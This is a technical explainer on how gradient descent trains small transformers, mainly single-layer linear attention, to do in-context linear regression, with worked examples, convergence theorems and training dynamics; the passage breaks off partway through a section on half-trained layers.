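# How gradient descent trains small transformers to learn from examples in a prompt, and when they can solve unseen tasks

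## Training on prompts and testing on a new task

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to learn a task from a few solved examples in its input, with no change to its weights. It drew wide attention in 2020 with GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. A user who typed "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" could get "dog" without asking for a translation. GPT-3 and its successors are transformers, networks that take in a sequence of vectors and use an operation called attention to combine information across it.

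When a language model solves a task from examples in its prompt, it is hard to tell whether it learned the task from those examples or whether they only identified a task that training had already stored in its weights. Nobody can list all the tasks in a web-sized body of text, so language models are poorly suited to settling this question. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* by training small transformers from scratch on made-up numerical tasks, so they knew exactly which tasks the network had seen and could test it on others. Most of the theory since then uses their set-up or a simpler version of it.

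### A prompt written out in numbers

In this setting, a task is a rule that turns an input x into a label y. The usual choice is linear regression, where the input x and the task w are both lists of d numbers, and the label is their inner product y = w·x (multiply matching entries, then add). A prompt consists of N inputs with their labels, all from one task, followed by a query, which is an input without a label.

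Take d = 2, N = 3 and the task w = (2, −1). The network never receives w itself. It receives this:

| | example 1 | example 2 | example 3 | query |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| x, first entry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| x, second entry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A person can solve it by eye. The first example shows that the first entry of w is 2, and the second shows that the other entry is −1. The third is consistent with both, so the query's label should be 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. The 0 in the bottom right corner is a placeholder for that label.

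The numbers in the table form the transformer's input matrix, usually called the embedding matrix E. Each column but the last stacks an input on its label as (x, y), and the last column is (x_query, 0), so E has d + 1 rows and N + 1 columns. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) used this format for one of the first proofs about training, and it remains standard. Because each input shares a column with its label, the network doesn't have to learn which label belongs to which input, as it did in earlier work by Garg and colleagues, where inputs and labels were in separate positions.

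### One attention layer

An attention layer multiplies each column of E by three learned matrices to produce a key, a query vector and a value vector. Only the query vector of the last column matters for the prediction. (The word "query" also refers to the input in that column, whose label the model must predict.) The layer scores each example by taking the inner product of its key with this query vector. It then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by a weight that depends on its score. The prediction is the bottom right entry of the output, in the position the placeholder occupied in E.

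The attention scores depend on the key and query matrices only through their product, so theorists often merge the two into a single key-query matrix. They do the same with the value matrix and the output projection that follows it.

Standard attention puts the scores through a softmax: it replaces each score s by exp(s) and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. Linear attention skips this step and uses the raw scores, divided by N. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the whole linear layer is

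E + W_PV E · (Eᵀ W_KQ E) / N

where W_PV holds the merged value weights and W_KQ the merged key and query weights. In much of the theory the scores ignore the labels and the values carry nothing but the labels. The prediction then shrinks to

ŷ = v · (1/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢᵀ A x_query)

with a single number v and a d-by-d matrix A left for training to choose.

Suppose that v = 1 and A is the identity matrix, so each score is the inner product of an example with the query. In the prompt above, the scores are 3, 1 and 4. Linear attention predicts (2·3 − 1·1 + 1·4)/3 = 3. With a softmax over the three examples, the weights are about 0.26, 0.035 and 0.705, and the prediction is about 1.19. Both predictions are below the correct answer, 5. Unlike linear attention, softmax attention outputs a weighted average of the labels, so its prediction can't exceed the largest label in the prompt, 2, unless v scales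 it up.

Averaging works much better when the query repeats an input from the prompt, because the layer can then put nearly all its weight on the matching examples. Proofs about softmax attention often assume this repetition. For instance, *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) draws every input from a fixed set of K perpendicular unit vectors, called features. The attention score of the query's feature is the total softmax weight on the examples that share it, and a score near one means a nearly correct prediction. The paper also leaves the query's own column out of the keys and values, because that column would take some of the weight and contribute only its placeholder label. In linear attention the placeholder does no harm, because a label of 0 adds 0 to the sum.

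### What training minimises

Each step of training draws a new task w, usually with every entry from a standard normal distribution, then draws N inputs and a query, computes the labels, and compares the network's prediction with the true label of the query. With θ standing for all the weights, the objective is

L(θ) = ½ · average of (ŷ_query − w·x_query)²

over random tasks and random inputs. Garg and colleagues used a slightly richer version, which scores the network at every position in the prompt, from the first label (with no examples to go on) to the last. Either way the objective rewards correct labels and nothing else. It contains no instruction about which method to use.

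L is the population loss if the average is over infinitely many prompts. Real training runs use a finite number, and *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) reflects this by averaging over a fixed number of training prompts. This matters because a network can fit a fixed set of prompts by memorising them, whereas prompts almost never repeat under the population loss.

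Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeated small steps, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L points in the direction of steepest increase and η is the step size, or learning rate. As the steps shrink towards zero, the path approaches a smooth curve that obeys dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), called gradient flow. Gradient flow suits proofs because mathematicians have many more tools for differential equations than for discrete steps, but it leaves out the effects of large steps and small random batches in real training. Zhang and colleagues analyse gradient flow on the population loss, so their theorems describe training with unlimited data and infinitely small steps.

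### Two gradient descents

Gradient descent appears in two easily confused roles in this literature. The first is the training procedure just described, which updates the attention weights θ using many prompts and stops before testing.

The other gradient descent takes place, if at all, while the trained network reads a single prompt. The weights θ stay fixed, but the layer's output may equal the result of running gradient descent on w, using the examples in that prompt and the loss (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². In the worked example, w starts at (0, 0). The average of yᵢxᵢ over the three examples is (1, 0), so one step with learning rate 1 moves w to (1, 0), and the prediction for the query (3, 1) is 3. Linear attention gave the same prediction above because both methods compute the same sum in a different order. Gradient descent first combines the examples into an estimate of w and then applies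 it to the query, while linear attention first compares each example with the query and then adds up the labels, weighted by those comparisons.

A second step would move w to (4/3, −1/3) and the prediction to about 3.67. Many more steps would bring w to the least-squares solution, (2, −1), which fits all three examples exactly, so a single step only roughly approximates regression.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, call training the outer loop, and the step on w happens inside the forward pass, the single run from input to output. No stored number changes in it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, are explicit about this. They prove that a transformer block with some context gives the same output as the block without it, once a particular simple matrix (of rank one) is added to the weights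 of the layer after attention. They call this update implicit because the hardware never computes it. They also give a warning that applies more widely: any sequence of additive changes can be rewritten as gradient steps on *some* loss. To say that a transformer imitates gradient descent is informative only if the loss is one that a person would recognise, such as squared error on the examples.

A transformer can learn to carry out a different method from the one that produced its training targets. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) studies transformers trained to reproduce the weights that ordinary gradient descent finds on a classification problem. These transformers end up performing normalised gradient descent, a variant that rescales the gradient at each step.

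### Weights built by hand

Garg and colleagues had shown that trained transformers could do regression in context, but not how they did it. Within months, two groups proposed an explanation by constructing weights that would let a transformer do it.

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer with a constant number of layers, and internal vectors of size proportional to d, can carry out one gradient step on one example. With vectors of size proportional to d², it can update a ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) to include one new example. Adding more layers allows the transformer to carry out more steps.

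The construction by von Oswald and colleagues is simpler, needing only one layer of linear attention. The key and query matrices copy the input part of a column and erase the label. The value matrix returns w₀·x − y, the error that a starting guess w₀ makes on that example. The projection multiplies the result by η/N. With w₀ = 0 and η = 1, this is the calculation in the worked example, except for a flipped sign, which the readout reverses.

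A construction of this kind shows that good weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Akyürek and colleagues bound what suffices to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm. When they trained transformers on noiseless data, the predictions were close to those of least squares and considerably further from those of a single gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues got a closer match between construction and training, at least for one linear layer on ten-dimensional problems with ten examples each. After a correction for scale, the trained matrices looked like the hand-built ones, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, so training had found something other than the stacked construction.

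Similar weights in one small experiment do not guarantee that training will find the one-step construction in general. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that this construction is a global minimum of the training loss, so no other setting of that layer does better. But the loss is not convex, because the prediction multiplies value weights by key-query weights, so gradient descent can in principle get stuck before it reaches the minimum. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) notes that the algorithms need specific parameter settings and that it was unclear whether non-convex training could find them. Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient flow does find them for one layer of linear attention, given suitable starting weights.

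Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubt that any of this carries over to language models. They distinguish the claim that *some* transformer weights imitate gradient descent on a given task from the claim that the weights produced by ordinary pretraining on text do so on every well-defined task. The constructions address only the first claim. They also ask how a network would learn the factor η/N, which changes with the number of examples and is undefined when there are none. The simplified models avoid this problem because Zhang and colleagues build the division by prompt length into the layer. The objection is also less pressing for standard attention, since a softmax automatically divides by a total. Their point about sparsity is harder to answer. At the vector size of Meta's language model LLaMa, the hand-built key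 and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, but the real ones are far less sparse.

### Four senses of "unseen task"

Nearly every paper in this area reports whether a network succeeds on unseen tasks, but "unseen" can mean at least four different things, and a network can succeed under one meaning and fail under another.

The mildest kind of new task is a fresh draw from the training distribution. Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on 20-dimensional linear functions with normally distributed weight vectors, then tested it on new vectors from the same distribution. Its error was 0.02 with 20 examples in the prompt and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where always answering 0 scores 1. Training had covered 32 million weight vectors, but in 20 dimensions a new vector is far from all of them. Even predicting with the best of those vectors each time would give an error of about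 0.2, so recall of stored tasks cannot account for the result.

An unseen task may also be a new combination of parts that training did cover. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, study tasks built from T steps with D options at each, for D^T tasks in all. In their simplest case, the input is a string of ten bits and the task is a secret pair of positions. The label is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The researchers held some of the 45 possible pairs out of training. A transformer that had to give the label directly did only slightly better than chance on the held-out pairs, however many others it had trained on. When the training prompts also included the intermediate step (the first secret bit, then the answer), performance became nearly perfect as the number of training pairs grew. If the training tasks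 are chosen adversarially, however, the network can fail even after training on nearly all of the tasks. *How Do Nonlinear Transformers Learn and Generalize in In-Context Learning?* (2024) calls unseen tasks of this sort "in-domain", and its guarantee requires the training tasks to cover all the relevant patterns and labels evenly.

Tasks from outside the training distribution are a harder test. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) took all their weight vectors from the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere but trained only on a cap around one pole. If the cap reached less than about 120° from the pole, the transformer did well on new tasks inside the cap and badly outside it. With a wider cap, it did about equally well everywhere, including regions it had never trained on. An ideal statistician who knew the training distribution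 would have failed outside the cap, because they would have ruled out every w there. Even a narrow cap contains ten linearly independent vectors, so every test vector is a weighted sum of possible training vectors. A more severe test restricts the training vectors to a lower-dimensional subspace, so that some test vectors also fall outside their span and training gives no information about the missing directions.

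The remaining case is a familiar kind of task on unfamiliar inputs. Deng and colleagues keep the distribution of w the same but use a different set of features in the test prompts. If the new features are perpendicular to all the old ones, the network does no better than random guessing. This is because training has shaped the key-query matrix only along the old features, so every score on perpendicular features is zero. The softmax then weights all examples equally, and the prediction is the average label.

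Zhang and colleagues name some of these differences. Under task shift, the test tasks come from a different distribution than the training tasks. Under covariate shift, the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs. Under query shift, the query comes from a different distribution than the examples in its own prompt. Garg and colleagues compared the first two by tripling either the weight vector or the inputs in prompts with 40 examples. Both changes triple the labels, since y = w·x, but the error rose from 0.0006 to only 0.028 when they scaled the weights, and to 0.58 when they scaled the inputs.

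## What linear attention has learned when training ends

Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow succeeds for one layer of linear attention, and they also derive a formula for the final weights. With that formula, they can calculate the layer's prediction and average error on any new task.

### The convergence theorem

Every input in a training prompt, including the query, comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Λ. Λ must be positive definite, so the inputs vary in every direction. Each prompt has its own task vector w, drawn from the d-dimensional standard normal distribution N(0, I), and N examples with noiseless labels y = w·x. Gradient flow on the population loss trains the merged key-query weights W_KQ and the merged value weights W_PV.

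The starting weights have a special form. W_PV is zero except for a positive number σ in its bottom right corner, the entry that reads out labels. W_KQ is zero except for its top left d-by-d block, which equals σΘΘᵀ. Here Θ can be any square matrix, for instance a random one, scaled so that the squared entries of ΘΘᵀ add up to 1. The two matrices then have the same size σ, if size means the square root of the sum of squared entries, and for this reason the start is called balanced. The theorem also limits how large σ can be:

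σ² · √d · ‖Γ‖ < 2, where Γ = (1 + 1/N) Λ + (tr(Λ)/N) I

The trace tr(Λ) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Λ, which equals the total variance of an input, and ‖Γ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Γ.

Under these assumptions, gradient flow converges to a global minimum of the loss. Writing c for the fourth root of tr(Γ⁻²), the weights approach these limits:

| | top left d-by-d block | bottom right corner | everything else |
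|--|--|--|--|
| W_KQ (key-query) | Γ⁻¹ / c | 0 | 0 |
| W_PV (value) | 0 | c | 0 |

The constant c has no effect on predictions, because the layer multiplies the two matrices' contributions together and c cancels.

### The prediction on a new prompt

With these weights, the layer's prediction for a test prompt of M examples is

ŷ = x_queryᵀ Γ⁻¹ (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ

The layer extracts only the average (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ from the examples. Since yᵢ = w·xᵢ, this average equals Λ̂w, where Λ̂ = (1/M) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ is the covariance matrix estimated from the prompt's inputs. Multiplying by Λ̂ distorts w, stretching it most in the directions where the inputs vary most. For example, if the two input entries have variances 4 and 1, a long prompt for the task w = (1, 1) gives an average near (4, 1).

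Multiplying by Γ⁻¹ removes the distortion. Γ is close to Λ when N is large, and Λ̂ is close to Λ when M is large. When both N and M are large, the product Γ⁻¹Λ̂w is close to w, so its inner product with x_query is close to the correct label.

This is almost the single gradient step from the previous section. A plain step from w = 0 with learning rate 1 would give the average, (4, 1) in the example, which predicts badly whenever Λ differs from the identity. The trained layer instead multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix, the preconditioner Γ⁻¹, before taking the step. This is called preconditioned gradient descent.

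Least squares inverts Λ̂, the covariance of the inputs in the prompt. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* points out that one layer of linear attention cannot do this, because its output is a low-degree polynomial in the numbers in the prompt, and a matrix inverse is a much more complicated function of them. The layer instead uses the same matrix for every prompt, fitted to the training inputs, so it fails when test inputs have a different covariance.

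Training settles on Γ⁻¹ rather than Λ⁻¹ because Λ̂ fluctuates from prompt to prompt. In one dimension, the layer multiplies Λ̂w by a number b, and its error is proportional to the average of (1 − bΛ̂)² over prompts. The error is smallest when b equals the average of Λ̂ divided by the average of Λ̂². The average of Λ̂ is Λ, but the fluctuations make the average of Λ̂² greater than Λ², so the best b is a little below 1/Λ. In d dimensions with normally distributed inputs, the average of Λ̂² is exactly ΓΛ, and the same reasoning gives Γ⁻¹.

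The terms in Γ that contain 1/N shrink predictions towards zero to allow for the noise in a prompt of N examples. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* describes the trace term as a regulariser that is stronger when prompts are short or inputs have high variance.

### An example with four dimensions and 31 examples

If d = 4, Λ = I and N = 31, then Γ = (1 + 1/31 + 4/31) I = (36/31) I. The trained layer therefore multiplies the average of yᵢxᵢ by 31/36, or about 0.86. The size limit allows any σ below about 0.93.

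If s stands for the scaling factor 31/36, the error formula of Zhang and colleagues simplifies in this case to

expected squared error = ‖w‖² · [ s²(d + 1)/M + (1 − s)² ]

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared entries of w, which is also the variance of the labels. For a test prompt of 31 examples, the bracket is 0.120 + 0.019, or exactly 5/36, so the layer's error is about 13.9% of the label variance. That is weak for a noiseless problem, since least squares needs only four examples to find w exactly.

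The term with 1/M comes from the scatter of Λ̂ around Λ, which averages out as the test prompt grows. The other term does not depend on M at all. Even with unlimited examples, the layer still multiplies by 31/36 and so predicts 31/36 of the correct label, which leaves an error of (5/36)², or about 1.9% of the variance. Training on longer prompts would reduce this remainder, as the same formula shows:

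| examples in the test prompt | error after training on N = 31 | error after training on N = 310 |
|--|--|--|
| 31 | 13.9% | 15.6% |
| 310 | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| unlimited | 1.9% | 0.03% |

The trained layer is tuned to the length of its training prompts. Training on longer prompts makes it slightly worse on short test prompts, because it doesn't shrink its predictions enough to account for the noise in an average over few examples.

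The same two sources of error appear for any Λ. Averaged over tasks w from N(0, I), the error is at most

(d + 1) tr(Λ)/M + (1 + 2d + κd²) tr(Λ)/N²

where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Λ. The training length enters as 1/N² because the shrinkage is a systematic bias of order 1/N, and squaring the error squares the bias. The test length enters as 1/M because the scatter is random, and the variance of an average falls in proportion to the number of examples.

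### Linear tasks far from the training tasks

In the error formula, the task vector w can be any vector. The weights depend on the inputs and the prompt length through Γ, but not on the particular training tasks. The prediction is also linear in w, so making w a hundred times longer makes the labels, predictions and errors a hundred times larger.

In the four-dimensional example, a typical training vector has a length of about 2. Training almost certainly never included a vector like w = (100, 0, 0, 0), yet the layer's error on that task is the same 13.9% of the label variance. So in this model, success on new tasks from the training distribution carries over to linear tasks far outside it. It helps that the training distribution, N(0, I), covers every direction equally and that the population loss averages over all tasks in it. With finitely many training tasks, the result can differ.

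The claim about "every linear task" needs a qualification when the input variances are very unequal. Suppose that d = 2, the input entries are independent with variances 1 and 0.01, and the training prompts have length N = 30. By the formula for Γ, the layer scales a task that depends only on the high-variance entry by about 0.94, but one that depends only on the low-variance entry by about 0.23. So on the second task it predicts less than a quarter of the correct label, however many examples the test prompt contains. With N = 3,000, the second factor rises to about 0.97. The guarantee therefore applies to long training prompts, and the length needed depends on the least variable direction of the input.

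This weakness remains after training because the low-variance entry contributes only about 1% of the label variance when w comes from N(0, I), so errors there add little to the loss. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* draws w from N(0, Λ⁻¹) instead, so each direction contributes equally to the labels. The best preconditioner is then a scalar multiple of Λ⁻¹, which shrinks all directions by the same factor.

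### Tasks that are not linear

When the labels in a prompt follow a nonlinear rule, the trained layer's prediction approaches x_queryᵀ Λ⁻¹ E[yx] as the training and test prompts grow longer, where E[yx] is the average of y times x over the distribution of examples. This is the prediction of the best linear fit, the rule of the form w·x with the smallest average squared error. For shorter prompts, Zhang and colleagues show that the layer's error equals the error of the best linear fit plus terms in 1/M and 1/N², as before. Random noise in the labels has a similar effect, averaging out as M grows if it has mean zero and is independent of the inputs.

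The best linear fit may still be poor. When the input is a single number drawn from N(0, 1), the rule y = x³ gives E[yx] = 3, so the layer predicts 3x, which leaves 40% of the label variance unexplained. For y = x², E[yx] is zero and the layer predicts 0 for every query. It cannot match even the average label, 1, because a rule of the form w·x has no constant term.

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* proves that training on nonlinear tasks does not remove the restriction to linear fits for a broad class of them. The inputs must come from N(0, I), and the distribution of tasks must stay the same when the inputs are rotated or the labels change sign. Neural networks of any depth with random normal weights meet the second condition. At the minimum of the training loss, the layer still performs one step of gradient descent on *linear* regression and only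 the learning rate may change, so the restriction in these cases comes from the architecture.

### The lowest point of the loss

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, also from 2023, reached the same final weights by finding which weights minimise the loss, without following training. For inputs with covariance Λ and w from N(0, I), the minimiser contains the same matrix Γ⁻¹, up to a rescaling that leaves predictions unchanged. This is the minimum over every possible pair of key-query and value matrices, so changing the entries that Zhang and colleagues start at zero would not lower the loss further.

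*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* adds normally distributed noise to the labels. For inputs from N(0, I), it proves that every global minimiser makes the same prediction, η Σ yᵢxᵢᵀx_query, with one best learning rate η. The proof rewrites the loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between the weight vector that the layer implicitly applies to the query and the ridge regression solution for the same prompt. The ridge solution is the best possible estimate here, but the layer cannot compute it. Because the problem is unchanged by rotation, the proof can replace the ridge solution in the loss with a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, which the layer can match exactly.

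Neither paper proves that training arrives at the minimum. Because the loss is not convex, that needs a separate argument.

### Why gradient flow reaches it

Under the theorem's starting conditions, the layer reduces to the form used in the previous section, a number v times a score matrix A. The entries that start at zero stay there because w is as likely to be positive as negative in any direction, so the gradients that would change those entries average to zero.

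The loss then depends only on the product vA and is convex in that product, with its minimum at Γ⁻¹. But training adjusts v and A separately, and the loss is not convex in the two together. For example, the loss (va − 1)², where v and a are numbers, is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but equals 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0). A convex function could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The gradient also vanishes at (0, 0), because the slope in each weight is proportional to the other weight. This point is a saddle, because the loss falls if both weights move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions.

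A two-layer linear network, which applies two layers of weights with nothing nonlinear between them, has a loss of this kind. The attention layer is such a network if we treat the d² products of an entry of (1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ and an entry of x_query as its input. The first layer sums these products, weighted by the entries of A, and the second multiplies the sum by v.

Linear networks were already well understood. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) shows that in a two-layer network, every point where the gradient is zero is either a global minimum or a saddle where the loss curves downward in some direction. It also shows that gradient descent avoids these saddles from almost every starting point. *Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) notes that with more than two layers, the loss can be too flat at the origin, where all the weights are zero, for this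 argument to work.

Zhang and colleagues prove something more definite for their starting weights. Gradient flow obeys

dA/dt = vΛ(I − vΓA)Λ

dv/dt = tr[Λ(I − vΓA)ΛAᵀ]

Both right-hand sides contain the mismatch I − vΓA, which is zero exactly when vA = Γ⁻¹. The equations also imply that v² and the sum of the squared entries of A change at the same rate. They are equal in a balanced start, so they stay equal throughout training.

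If v fell to zero, the layer could get stuck at a saddle. The size limit on σ prevents this by making the starting loss lower than the loss of a layer that always predicts 0. Any layer with v = 0 has that same loss, and gradient flow never raises the loss, so v cannot reach zero. A further estimate shows that v stays above a fixed positive number.

When v stays away from 0, the squared length of the gradient is at least a positive constant μ times the gap between the current loss and the minimum (the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality). The gap therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μt), which completes the proof. For small starting weights, μ is roughly proportional to σ², so the guaranteed speed can be very low. Balance also determines how the final product is split between v and A. In the four-dimensional example, v ends near 1.31 and A near 0.66 I, which gives the required product of (31/36)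 I.

### Other starting points and training methods

Ordinary networks do not start in perfect balance, and Zhang and colleagues left other initialisations open. In *Dynamical Behaviors of the Gradient Flows for In-Context Learning*, Lu, Lu and Nowicki (2024) analysed the same two equations from every starting value of v and A. The quantity κ, defined as v² minus the sum of the squared entries of A, stays constant during training, so each path remains on one surface. On every such surface, the points with vA = Γ⁻¹ attract nearby paths, and all other resting points are saddles with v = 0. Almost every start leads to a solution, because the starts that lead to a saddle have probability zero under any ordinary random draw. If κ is positive, v can never reach zero, so there are no saddles.

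The starting imbalance affects only how the product is split between v and A. With κ = 3 in the four-dimensional example, v ends near 1.95 and A near 0.44 I, or both with the opposite sign, and the predictions are identical to those after a balanced start. Training can therefore reach the solution without balance or the size limit. Those conditions give an explicit convergence rate and a guarantee for every permitted start, whereas the more general result has rare exceptions.

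The zero entries are a more serious restriction. Lu and colleagues derived the equations with all the relevant entries free, but worked out the resting points only for one-dimensional inputs. In that case they found a second kind of solution, in which the keys carry the labels and the values carry the inputs. This reversal makes no difference in one dimension, because the layer multiplies the two numbers anyway, and both arrangements reach the same minimal loss. But in higher dimensions the reversed arrangement can recover only one direction of w, so the one-dimensional result doesn't show what happens when a larger layer starts with small random numbers everywhere.

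The simple formula for Γ comes from assuming normally distributed inputs, but for other inputs the best matrix in the reduced layer still follows from the averages of Λ̂ and Λ̂². *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that ordinary gradient descent, which takes finite steps, also reaches a global minimum, given a suitable step size and start, when a linear attention layer must output an estimate of w itself instead of a label. For prompts drawn from a mixture of several kinds of linear regression, *In-context Learning for Mixture of Linear Regressions* (2024) proves convergence under gradient flow, again from a structured start and with task vectors that average to zero.

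*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) extends the argument to softmax attention. With long enough prompts, a softmax layer trained by gradient flow gets arbitrarily close to the loss that linear attention reaches with infinitely long prompts. The result relies on softmax and linear attention becoming alike as prompts grow, so it is weak evidence about short prompts.

These proofs about linear attention all merge the key and query weights into one matrix, or use an equivalent reduced form, whereas real transformers train them separately. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) studies separate weights from a small start. With two of the other weight matrices held at a fixed size, the remaining ones stay balanced and share a common size, w(t). The layer then descends the same loss as a reduced model with one adjustable scale, but that scale is now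 w(t) to the fifth power. Separate weights can therefore reach the same solution along a very different path. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) also notes that merging the weights can markedly change the training trajectory.

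## How linear attention learns over the course of training

The convergence theorem of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett describes the layer only at the end of training. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) works out the whole path for two versions of the layer, one with merged key-query matrices and one with separate key and query weights. Both end with the same predictor, which multiplies the average of yᵢxᵢ by Γ⁻¹. The loss stays flat and then falls once with merged weights, but with separate weights it can fall in as many steps as the inputs have dimensions. If training stops partway through these steps, the layer fails completely on some tasks.

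The training data again have inputs from N(0, Λ), task vectors from N(0, I) and noiseless labels. The layer now has H heads, which are attention operations that run in parallel, and it sums their outputs.

### Merged keys and queries

Head i has a value weight vᵢ and a d-by-d key-query matrix Aᵢ. If β stands for the average (1/N) Σ yₙxₙ over the examples in the prompt, the prediction is

ŷ = Σ vᵢ βᵀAᵢ x_query

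with the sum running over the heads. As with a single head, this is a two-layer linear network, and each head acts as one hidden unit. Its inputs, the products of an entry of β and an entry of x_query, are known as cubic features because each multiplies a label, an example input and a query input. The equivalence is exact, so the attention layer and the linear network follow the same path if they start from the same weights.

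The gradient of the loss is still zero at only two kinds of point: saddles, where the layer predicts 0 for every query, and global minima, where the sum of vᵢAᵢ equals Γ⁻¹.

Small random starting weights put the layer close to the saddle. There, v grows at a rate proportional to A, and A grows at a rate proportional to v, so both grow exponentially from a tiny base. The plateau lasts for about

(τ / ‖Λ²‖) · ln(1/w_init)

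where w_init is the starting size of the weights, τ is a unit of time set by the learning rate, and ‖Λ²‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Λ². Because of the logarithm, each tenfold cut in the starting size adds the same fixed delay.

For white inputs, where Λ = I, Zhang, Singh and colleagues solved the equations completely in the limit of very small starting weights. The prediction is s(t) βᵀx_query, where

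s(t) = e^(2√d·t/τ) / [ (1 + (d+1)/N)(e^(2√d·t/τ) − 1) + √d/w_init² ]

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays near zero, rises quickly and levels off. With d = 4 and N = 31, it levels off at 31/36, the scaling factor found earlier for the fully trained layer. If w_init = 0.01, s reaches half of its final value at t = 2.44τ. At half that time, it is still below 1% of its final value, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes only 1.10τ. Smaller starting weights delay the rise without slowing it. If w_init = 0.0001, the midpoint moves to 4.74τ, but the rise from 10% to 90% still takes 1.10τ.

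No such formula is available for general Λ. A conservation law keeps the matrices Aᵢ of all the heads nearly parallel, so eight heads behave much like one. On the plateau, these matrices are roughly proportional to Λ², and as the loss falls they turn towards Γ⁻¹.

For example, suppose the input has four independent entries with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and N = 31. On the plateau, Λ² gives the first entry 16 times as much weight as the last. At the end of training, Γ⁻¹ gives the first entry less than a third as much weight as the last. The low-variance entries therefore catch up later, but without another plateau, because all the entries share the same value weights, which have already grown.

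### Separate keys and queries

In the simplest separate version, head i has a key vector kᵢ and a query vector qᵢ, each with d entries:

ŷ = Σ vᵢ (β·kᵢ)(qᵢ·x_query)

Head i has the key-query matrix kᵢqᵢᵀ, which has rank one, so the head uses only one direction in β and one in the query. With at least d heads, the layer can make every prediction that the merged version can. But training adjusts a product of three factors instead of two, which changes the loss surface.

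The relevant directions are the eigenvectors e₁, …, e_d of Λ, also known as the principal components of the inputs. They are perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary without correlation, and the eigenvalue λⱼ is the variance along eⱼ. In the four-entry example they are just the coordinate axes. The matrix Γ has the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues

γⱼ = λⱼ + (λⱼ + tr(Λ))/N

Zhang, Singh and colleagues prove that the layer has a resting point for every subset of the eigenvectors. At each one, the heads together apply the correct factor 1/γⱼ along the directions in the subset and ignore the others. The only remaining error is along the ignored directions, so heads confined to the learned directions have zero gradient. Heads with all their weights at zero do not move either, because the gradient of each of a head's three factors is proportional to the product of the other two.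 With one for each subset, the layer has 2^d resting points with distinct predictions, or 16 in the example. Only the one with every direction learned is the global minimum.

When the weights start small, training passes close to only d + 1 of these resting points. It begins near the one where nothing has been learned, then learns e₁, then e₂, and so on in order of decreasing variance. This pattern is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics because training moves from one saddle to the next.

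The order comes from the equations for a head with small weights:

τ dk/dt = v Λ²q

τ dq/dt = v Λ²k

Multiplying by Λ² amplifies the component along eⱼ by λⱼ², so the key and query vectors grow fastest along e₁ and align with it. Once one head has learned e₁, the remaining error has no component along e₁, and the next head's key and query vectors align with e₂ in the same way.

When a head has aligned with eⱼ, and its three factors have the same size v, a single equation describes its growth:

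τ dv/dt = λⱼ² v² (1 − γⱼv³)

The head stops growing when v³ = 1/γⱼ, which gives the required factor along eⱼ. While v is small, the last bracket is close to 1, and the head takes about τ/(λⱼ² v₀) to escape from a starting size v₀. From the same start, a direction with variance 0.1 therefore takes 16 times as long as one with variance 0.4, which is why later plateaus tend to last longer.

The starting size also matters far more than in the merged version. With the merged version's two factors, growth is proportional to v and the length of the plateau depends on ln(1/v₀). With three factors, growth is proportional to v² and the length depends on 1/v₀, so a tenfold smaller start makes the plateau about ten times as long. Differences between the heads' random starting weights accumulate, so the timing of the later drops varies more from run to run.

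The 2^d resting points are proved to exist, but the account of how training moves between them assumes that each head aligns with one eigenvector while the other heads barely move. In simulations with four dimensions and four heads, the key weights aligned this way, and the loss settled close to the predicted values in six runs. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) later derived the head-by-head order for a layer with d heads that start aligned with the eigenvectors.

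### What a half-trained layer can do

After learning m directions, the layer predicts

ŷ = Σ (β·eⱼ)(eⱼ·x_query)/γⱼ, summed over j = 1, …, m

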